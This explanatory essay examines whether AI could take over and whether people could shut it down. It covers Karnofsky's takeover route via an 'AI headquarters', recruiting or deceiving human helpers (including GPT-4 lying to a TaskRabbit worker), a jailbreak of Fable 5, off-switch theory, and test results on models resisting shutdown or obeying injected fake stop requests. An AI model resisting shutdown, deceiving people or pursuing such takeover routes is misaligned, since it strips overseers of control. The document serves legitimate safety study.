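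Dependence on people also deters only a system that cares about its own future and understands what it depends on. AI Impacts concedes that some people kill others and themselves, and that an AI might do the same, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power or kill everyone. That makes deliberate self-destruction less likely, but an AI could still overestimate its ability to manage alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that even a self-preserving AI could act against people without being sure its plan would work if it expected its developer to replace it, because it would lose by waiting anyway.

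The Existential Risk Observatory criticised RAND for concentrating on ways to kill everyone directly. It argued that conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The organisation also objected that RAND had no reason to assume a far more intelligent system would limit itself to three known methods.

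The comparison with Rotterdam is limited because Germany had an army in the Netherlands that could occupy the country, and an AI would need some equivalent to make people obey after the first shock. The reply also changes the question from extinction, which RAND set out to study, to conquest. That change is fair when the issue is whether AI is dangerous, because a lasting loss of human control is a disaster even if everyone survives. An AI could take lasting control while people kept running the power stations for it, whether for pay, under threat or without realising whom they were working for.

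An AI could become self-sufficient after taking control. Cotra thinks an AI could control the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and that it might manipulate or coerce them into building the infrastructure it needs, perhaps in secret. In that case, the dependence that RAND and AI Impacts describe would delay extinction but not prevent it. The delay would help only if people could use it to regain control, for example by refusing to work or cutting the power.

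People might also not know how much time they had. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work and nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. She argues that developers should put control measures in place before AI is obviously self-sufficient, because it might already have taken over by then.

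## Power through people: persuasion, dependence and the withdrawal of popular models

An AI that needs human workers could try to recruit them. A hosted model starts with no robots and no copies outside its provider's control, but it is in contact with a great many people, who can rent buildings, move equipment and vote. Some might act for the model because it persuaded or paid them, and others might resist switching it off because they rely on it.

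### Karnofsky's route from servers to power

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how AI systems without bodies might take over. He assumes that they coordinate against humanity, without arguing that they would want to, and asks whether they could succeed in killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. The systems he considers can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, but he doesn't assume that they have superhuman intelligence.

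The argument starts with numbers. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10<sup>30</sup> operations for training and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for each running copy:

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips. Companies would probably put them to work throughout the economy, and the AIs would mostly behave well while their numbers grew.

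At this stage people could still shut down the few places where most of the servers are, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without being switched off. The AIs might use money, promises or threats to get people to rent it for them. Or they might deceive a company into thinking its servers were doing normal work. From their headquarters, they could develop weapons, break into other computer systems or have robots built with hidden back doors.

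| Step | Many copies? | Human helpers? | Physical independence from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies deploy the AI widely | Yes | Yes, as ordinary staff and customers | No |
| The AIs wait and coordinate | Yes | No | No |
| They secure a headquarters | Not necessarily | Yes, unless they deceive a company or already control weapons | Partly. People may supply the power but must not be able to cut it off |
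| The headquarters grows | Yes | Yes, until robots can replace them | Increasingly |
| They overpower everyone else | Yes | Possibly | Yes, at least enough to survive a counterattack |

Karnofsky thinks a small number of AIs could also be dangerous. A single AI could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself and recruit a few people, who would then rent computing power for many more copies. In this scenario, the large number of copies would be a result of the AI's early successes.

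The third step is the hardest for a hosted model. It can't use a rented server until somebody copies its weights there, which takes an insider or a serious security failure. Until then, the provider can shut down every copy. A model that deceives its provider avoids this problem because it can operate from the provider's own data centre, where nobody sees a reason to shut it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did fake small parts of their records. Deceiving a whole company for months would be much harder, since customers would notice missing work.

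Karnofsky also considers the objection that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check. He replies that this would not help if the AIs coordinated against people, so his answer depends heavily on his starting assumption that they would. OpenAI's agents did coordinate without orders, but nearly all of them ran on the same model. Systems from rival developers would have to rely on each other not to reveal the plan.

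### How persuasive AI is

Recruiting helpers takes persuasion, which researchers can measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

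The researchers gave most of the human persuaders strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals and did about eight hours of paid research. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers, and the canvassers had typically already held about 10,000 conversations.

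| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they caused (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate analysis, in which its lead over uncoached debaters was 6.0 points. During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

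Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell the two apart.

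The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

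Helping an AI take over would require far more of people than these experiments did. Giving 21 pence to a children's charity is cheap and respectable, while an engineer who stole a model's weights could lose their job and go to prison. The participants were also paid volunteers. But the researchers did not test repeated conversations, and average effects don't show how the most receptive people would respond. If a model talked to 100 million people and one in a million agreed to help, it would have 100 helpers.

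Recruiting on that scale also risks exposure. If a model asks 1,000 people to do something obviously wrong, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the probability that nobody does is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.004%. The provider of a hosted model may also be able to read the conversations. People who don't know what they are helping with have nothing to report, so a rogue AI might do better by paying people for harmless-looking tasks than by winning supporters.

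### Agents that hire people

An early example comes from OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4 in 2023. In an exercise that researchers had set up, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve an online test that websites use to keep out software. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, extends the idea to physical work. People list their skills and rates, and AI agents can book them for errands such as collecting a parcel. But somebody normally has to set up the agent and give it money, and the site can close the agent's account. One errand is very different from a workforce that runs a data centre for an AI against its owner's wishes. An agent could split a harmful project into innocent errands, but it would still need a hosted model to coordinate them, which the provider could withdraw.

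### Why people might not press the button

A model can be hard to switch off even if it has not tried to influence anyone. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares the problem to the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The board had the power to remove him and used it, but took him back under pressure from the people around it.

Shutting down an AI would hurt specific people, such as customers who rely on it and employees who own shares in the company, while the benefit, a lower risk of some uncertain disaster, would be spread across everyone. If the shutdown worked, there would be no disaster to prove that it had been necessary. The people in charge therefore have reasons to wait for better evidence, and may end up deciding in a hurry. Even a successful shutdown can be reversed by accident, as happened when Microsoft withdrew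 its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, then put it back online a week later.

One reader of the article argued that Altman returned because the board never gave a convincing reason for firing him, so switching off an AI would work if there were a good reason to do it. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but the evidence about a dangerous AI may be unclear when it matters most, as it was when OpenAI let its hacking tests continue after the alert of 27 June.

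#### GPT-4o: users get a model back

OpenAI had faced pressure of this kind in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they treated GPT-4o as a companion and found its replacement cold. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

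The switch worked both times. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not to stop a dangerous model, so it lost little by giving in. Its reversal therefore does not show that it would restore a model it believed to be dangerous. But the episode shows that attached users can reverse a withdrawal within days, without the model planning anything. The second withdrawal succeeded after most users had moved on, whereas a developer might have to withdraw a dangerous model at the height of its popularity.

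#### Claude Fable 5: a government orders a withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but cooperated when the researchers asked it to "fix this code", according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the government's action to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

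Accounts of what happened next conflict. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* summarises press reports that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company was suddenly given 90 minutes to remove it and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying Politico, describes three calls between senior officials and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argued that the government had misunderstood the problem. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as writing that Amodei had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

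The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It was an export control that barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a commercial model, but it complied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody, which turned the government's restriction into a complete shutdown.

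The jailbreak was probably not dangerous. Anthropic later tested it and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but about 100 security professionals also called for the government to reverse the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Officials may also have been concerned about who was using the jailbreak. Financial Express relays a report that the government suspected a group linked to China, on evidence that remains unclear. Anthropic disputed this.

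Users could still turn to other models after the Fable 5 shutdown. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that new sessions switched to the user's default model or to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed until developers chose another model. The shutdown affected customers in Britain and India. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, Ashish Tandon of the security company Indusface said the episode had broken the assumption that the best technology stays available to anyone who licenses it.

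The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic said it stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concern about foreign nationals.

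The government acted about a day after Jassy reportedly raised the problem, whereas OpenAI took 22 days after the alert about its agents to reach a lasting halt. An outside authority can be quicker to stop a model because it does not lose the revenue. Second Thoughts recommends giving the decision to an independent body for this reason, but also calls for clear criteria set in advance, which the order lacked. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the order was a false alarm, and more false alarms could make people less willing to use the switch.

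The case is also a weak test of whether people would give up something they depend on. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so hardly anyone could have built an essential service around it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Sacks wrote the day after the order that officials, too, hoped the model would return to general release once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

### Losing control with nothing to switch off

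OpenAI and the US government each had a particular model to withdraw, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI going rogue. Companies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do more of people's work at lower cost, competition pushes each organisation to use it. People then have less to bargain with, since a strike by workers nobody needs has little effect. Organisations that have grown rich through AI can also influence laws and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

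The result could be a lasting loss of human control. The AI would have to be many, but it could stay on its owners' machines and rely on human technicians. If the argument is right, it is a counterexample to premise (1), that grave harm requires AI to be many, mobile and self-sufficient. It is also a problem for premise (3), that people can switch AI off. Every system might be doing what its owner wants, so no malfunction would alert people to the danger, and a company that shut down its own AI would lose business to competitors that did not.

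The best objection to the argument is that people would still own the companies, vote and have obedient AI systems to advise them. The change would take years, and those advisers could warn people about it and help them organise against it, so it is hard to see why everyone would let it continue. Defenders can answer that people can know about a problem and still be unable to solve it alone, and that obedient AI serves its owner, who may be profiting from the change.

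That answer better explains how most people could lose influence to a few owners than how humanity could lose control. For that to happen, the owners would also have to hand their decisions to AI, perhaps because anyone who insisted on understanding them would fall behind. This is possible, but nobody has seen it happen to a whole society. The GPT-4o protest shows the kind of influence at stake. Users could make OpenAI reverse its decision because it wanted their subscriptions, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that organisations will stop needing people in this way.

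### Keeping weaker models ready

Switching off a model is most disruptive when nothing can take over its work. One proposal would require providers to keep weaker, more trustworthy models ready as substitutes, much as hospitals must keep backup generators.

For each important use, the provider and its customer would choose a fallback and test it in advance. Suppose a company uses a model to watch for cyberattacks, and the provider receives credible reports that copies of that model are planning one. The provider would send the company's requests to an older model, with instructions adapted to it, and the company would put human specialists on call. The provider would restore the stronger model after finding and fixing the problem. Some uses might need a fallback without AI.

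A simple calculation shows how a substitute affects the decision. If a shutdown would completely prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when:

Probability of harm × size of harm > daily cost of the shutdown × number of days

In an invented example, a model provides services worth $100 million a day and might cause $100 billion of damage. An 18-day shutdown with no substitute costs $1.8 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of that damage is above 1.8%. A fallback that preserves 90% of the value reduces the cost to $180 million and the threshold to 0.18%, so people could justify a shutdown on much weaker evidence.

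Anthropic's use of Opus 4.8 during the suspension was a partial version of this. It worked for people using Anthropic's own products, but not for outside software that specifically requested Fable 5. Since Fable 5 returned, Anthropic has also switched to Opus 4.8 for requests that the new classifier blocks, so it can withhold the stronger model from one request at a time.

A substitute from the same developer may share the original's faults, and it would not help if the developer's own systems were compromised. Second Thoughts therefore also advises against letting too much of the economy depend on a single AI design. Customers would have to practise switching as well, because a weaker model may not be able to do work they have redesigned around a stronger one.

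## Would an AI system accept being switched off? The off-switch game and shutdown tests

A provider with a substitute ready still has to stop the original model. Most of the systems described so far did nothing to prevent their own shutdown. Knight Capital's router could not detect that anyone wanted to disconnect it, and OpenAI's agents stopped when the company ended their runs. Premise (3), the claim that people can switch AI off, would be much weaker if a system resisted shutdown. Theorists have asked when a rational agent would choose not to disable its off switch, and since 2025 several groups have tested whether language models allow a shutdown.

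### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system could have reason to avoid being switched off even without an evolved survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises his point by saying that a robot that is indifferent between life and death must still avoid death if dying would prevent it from reaching its goal. The paper also quotes a shorter version from co-author Stuart Russell, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

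Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a report tonight. It expects a 90% chance of success if it leaves its off switch alone and a 95% chance if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch is the better choice, even if the agent places no value on existing. The same reasoning works for almost any goal, so theorists call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning a subgoal that helps with many different final goals.

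The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. An agent that values obedience more than a gain of five percentage points in its chance of success will leave the switch alone. Thorstad adds that, to support fears of extinction, the argument would have to hold even for agents whose continued operation would cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have.

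Omohundro's argument therefore shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown, but not that this reason will outweigh the others.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the balance of reasons with a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that would be worth an amount U to the human. It wants what is best for the human but is unsure what U is. It has three options:

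- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Without the human, the robot has to rely on its average estimate, so the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worse, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 in every case, and therefore on average.

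Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot defers because the human has information it lacks. It has an incentive to keep its off switch working, since the switch lets the human prevent the bad outcome without giving up the good one.

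#### Fallible humans and confident robots

People make mistakes, however. Suppose that with probability e the human makes the wrong choice, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43. If the human errs more often, the robot switches itself off, which is at least safe.

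For a more confident robot, which gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e. It defers only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18, and bypasses the human above that rate. The table extends the example to even more confident robots.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if the human errs less than | Otherwise it |
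|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% of the time | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% | Acts |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% | Acts |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% | Acts |

Few human overseers could meet the standard in the last two rows. OpenAI's staff let their hacking test continue after the 27 June alert, and the US government may have restricted access to Claude Fable 5 over a harmless jailbreak. A confident system that knew of such cases might reasonably expect people to be wrong more than 2% of the time.

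A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being good, but the robot has wrongly concluded that the chance is 99%, and the human makes mistakes 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. Acting is really worth −2 and deferring would have been worth 5.3, so the robot has ignored the off switch in the kind of case the switch is meant for.

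A constant error rate is a simplification. In the paper's own model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the human wrongly stops a +10 action about 12% of the time but lets a −20 action through only about 2% of the time. The robot that is 90% confident would defer to this human, because deferring is worth about 7.9 and acting is worth 7, but the robot that is 99% confident still would not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

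The game's most important assumption is that the robot wants what the human wants. A robot with a fixed goal of its own would learn nothing useful from the human's decision and would be in the same position as the agent with the report. The game describes a system that would be safe to switch off, but not how to build one. Developers can't yet write "whatever is good for people" into a language model as its goal, or check that training has put it there.

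### Corrigibility and interruptible learning

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues set out how such a system should behave. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

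Soares and his colleagues looked for a way to modify an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could achieve was an agent that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to protect or repair the switch, and a small side benefit could lead it to disable the switch.

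The off-switch game gives one explanation for this. If the robot treats the human's choice as random, deferring has no advantage. In the example where acting is worth 7, deferring to a coin toss is worth only 3.5. The robot gains from the switch only if it takes a press as evidence that it was about to do something harmful.

A large penalty for resisting shutdown would not be enough if it were finite, because a big enough reward for the task could outweigh it. Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, cites a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Designers would therefore need to rank obeying a stop command above every other objective. Benavoli and colleagues note that this works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the sudden stop.

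In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined a related problem with agents that learn from rewards. For example, if people stop a delivery robot whenever it goes near a busy road, it earns less reward on those trips. It may learn to avoid the road, which is fine, but the problem is that it may instead learn to avoid the people who stop it. Perez reports that Orseau and Armstrong found such an agent can learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them, and that only some learning algorithms can be made safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions do not distort what the agent learns.

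Safe interruptibility addresses what an agent learns from past interruptions. A language model may never have been interrupted in training, but it can read that a shutdown is coming and infer that its task will be left unfinished, which gives it a reason to resist that safe interruptibility does not remove.

### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published three theorems about why the problem is hard. Thorstad explains the first in detail. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. He also assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

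Under these conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to stop the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will try to get it pressed. Suppose an agent values running at 10 and shutdown at 4, and the chance that the button is pressed is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one.

| Agent's choice | Value if shutdown is worth 4 | Value if shutdown is worth 12 |
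|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 7 | 11 |
| Try to prevent a press | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Try to cause a press | 4.6 | 11.8 |

Leaving the button alone is never the best choice in the table. The agent has a reason to interfere unless it is indifferent between the two futures, and most useful agents will prefer one. Perez summarises the other theorems as showing that agents will often interfere even when they have to give something up to do so, and that the qualities that make them useful, such as patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones, can strengthen their incentive to interfere.

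Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out a person's request to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. The request can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would do harm, as in the off-switch game. Also, an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it disobeys them. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption that tampering does not matter in itself.

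The objection's logic is sound, but it depends on the agent having acquired the dog's good habits. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent would need this special training only if it were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Neither argument establishes what training produces, so part of the disagreement can be settled only by experiments.

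Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths. Such an agent would try to do as well as possible in the time it has, but wouldn't try to get more. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents that came close to this ideal in simple grid-based games.

Thorstad argues that Thornley's training method would greatly reduce an agent's performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 100 coins in a longer one. An ordinary agent chooses the longer game and gets 100, while an agent trained in Thornley's way picks each length half the time and averages 50.5. The loss grows without limit as the longer game becomes more valuable. Developers who compete on performance might not accept that loss, particularly if they doubt that their systems would resist shutdown.

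### Giving an AI the goal of being switched off

Jarryd Martin and colleagues, and later Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, considered agents that want to be shut down. Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea as a fail-safe. The AI's main goal is to shut itself down, but its developers make this difficult. Its second goal is to do useful work. A weak system does the work because it cannot reach the off switch, but a system strong enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and shuts itself down.

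Conitzer's design puts one sandbox inside another, with the off switch between them. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, and the inner one just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI out of it. For example, they could set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit will shut it down. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting websites, could then switch itself off immediately.

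Unlike an ordinary alarm, this one does not depend on people noticing the danger, and the AI has no reason to hide from it. But an AI with this goal that could not reach the switch might misbehave so badly that people would switch it off. Conitzer warns that it might also delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to make sure the plan works, or build other AI systems to check that it has really stopped. Training might also fail to give it the intended goal.

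The main objection is that a company whose system keeps shutting itself down has a product that does not work, and the obvious fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox. Perez points out that the scheme relies on developers to stop building stronger AI once a system shuts itself down, which no engineer can guarantee. Conitzer raises this problem too, and also notes that society might come to depend on an AI that one day reaches the switch. The shutdown would then remove an essential service along with a dangerous system.

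### Palisade's test and Google DeepMind's reply

This theory doesn't show what existing models do. The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, the non-profit that later ran the replication experiment. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues there gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems.

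OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, according to Thorstad. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the user made clear that this applied even if the task was unfinished. The rate fell to 2% when the user told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

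The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers can put instructions in a system prompt, hidden text that is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. Perez reports that most models resisted shutdown more often when the order to allow it was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. Across more than 100,000 trials, some models resisted up to 97% of the time. A developer would naturally put a shutdown rule in the system prompt, so this result is a practical concern whatever its cause.

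Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered a less alarming explanation. Its researchers rebuilt the test for their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything but an immediate stop as a failure, even a harmless delay.

| Version of the test | How often Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at once |
|---|---|
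| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task was finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs. If the models had wanted to survive for their own sake, they should have resisted more when threatened with being wiped and replaced, and they should have resisted a shutdown after the task as much as one during it. Google DeepMind concluded that the models were trying to finish the task and that it was unclear which of two conflicting instructions they should follow.

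In 33% of the failures in the original version, the model's written reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. There were far fewer failures after a warning, but 89% of them included this reasoning.

A model that allows shutdown in all 1,000 test runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test. An operator in an emergency may not have the best wording at hand.

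A reader of the post argued that it had dismissed an interesting finding, that the models recognised avoiding shutdown would help them finish but gave more weight to explicit instructions. Developers can't write an explicit instruction against every harmful shortcut, and the reader expected this kind of reasoning to strengthen as companies train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrower explanation, that a model protects the task it has just been given but has no general tendency to preserve itself.

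Omohundro's argument applies to any unfinished goal, so in principle this distinction doesn't matter. It does matter in practice. If resistance comes from a task the operator set, the operator can withdraw the task or rank it below shutdown. A goal that the model acquired in training and pursues everywhere would be much harder to override, but neither study found good evidence of one.

### What the 2026 tests found

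The most extensive recent test is by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*. They took records of agents working on software tasks, cut each one short, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to continue. Researchers can turn almost any record of agent work into a shutdown test this way, so models are less likely to have seen the test in training.

The researchers used 50 tasks from each of three collections: software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 2, and real developers' sessions with a coding agent from SWE-chat. They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The wordings ranged from a plain order to stop to a warning that the agent had used 95% of its computing budget.

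The test also let the models check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from the trusted operator. Agents often read text written by strangers, some of which may contain fake commands, so an agent that ignores an unverified request to stop could be resisting shutdown or sensibly ignoring an attacker.

With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the SWE-chat tests. In these cases they refused, postponed the stop or carried on with the work. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results, along with two smaller experiments that had no signature check. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in data the agent was reading, so stopping was the wrong response.

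| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

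When the models had no way to verify requests, those that stopped most reliably for the operator also tended to stop for an impostor. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 fake ones. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none of the fake requests but ignored almost half of the genuine ones. Perez cites a real case in which an agent shut itself down and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. If a hospital or a power company relies on an agent, an off switch that anyone can press is a weakness.

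The signature check did not eliminate the problem. In SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures, or around 0.9% of all tests, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may have resulted from confusion about the controls, because in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures that the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In others, the model put the task first. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

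Rates of noncompliance varied widely with the situation. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of the plainest requests in SWE-chat, three times its average there. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6% near the start of a record to 6.1% near the end, when the work was almost done. A developer that tested only one wording at one point could easily miss cases where its model resists.

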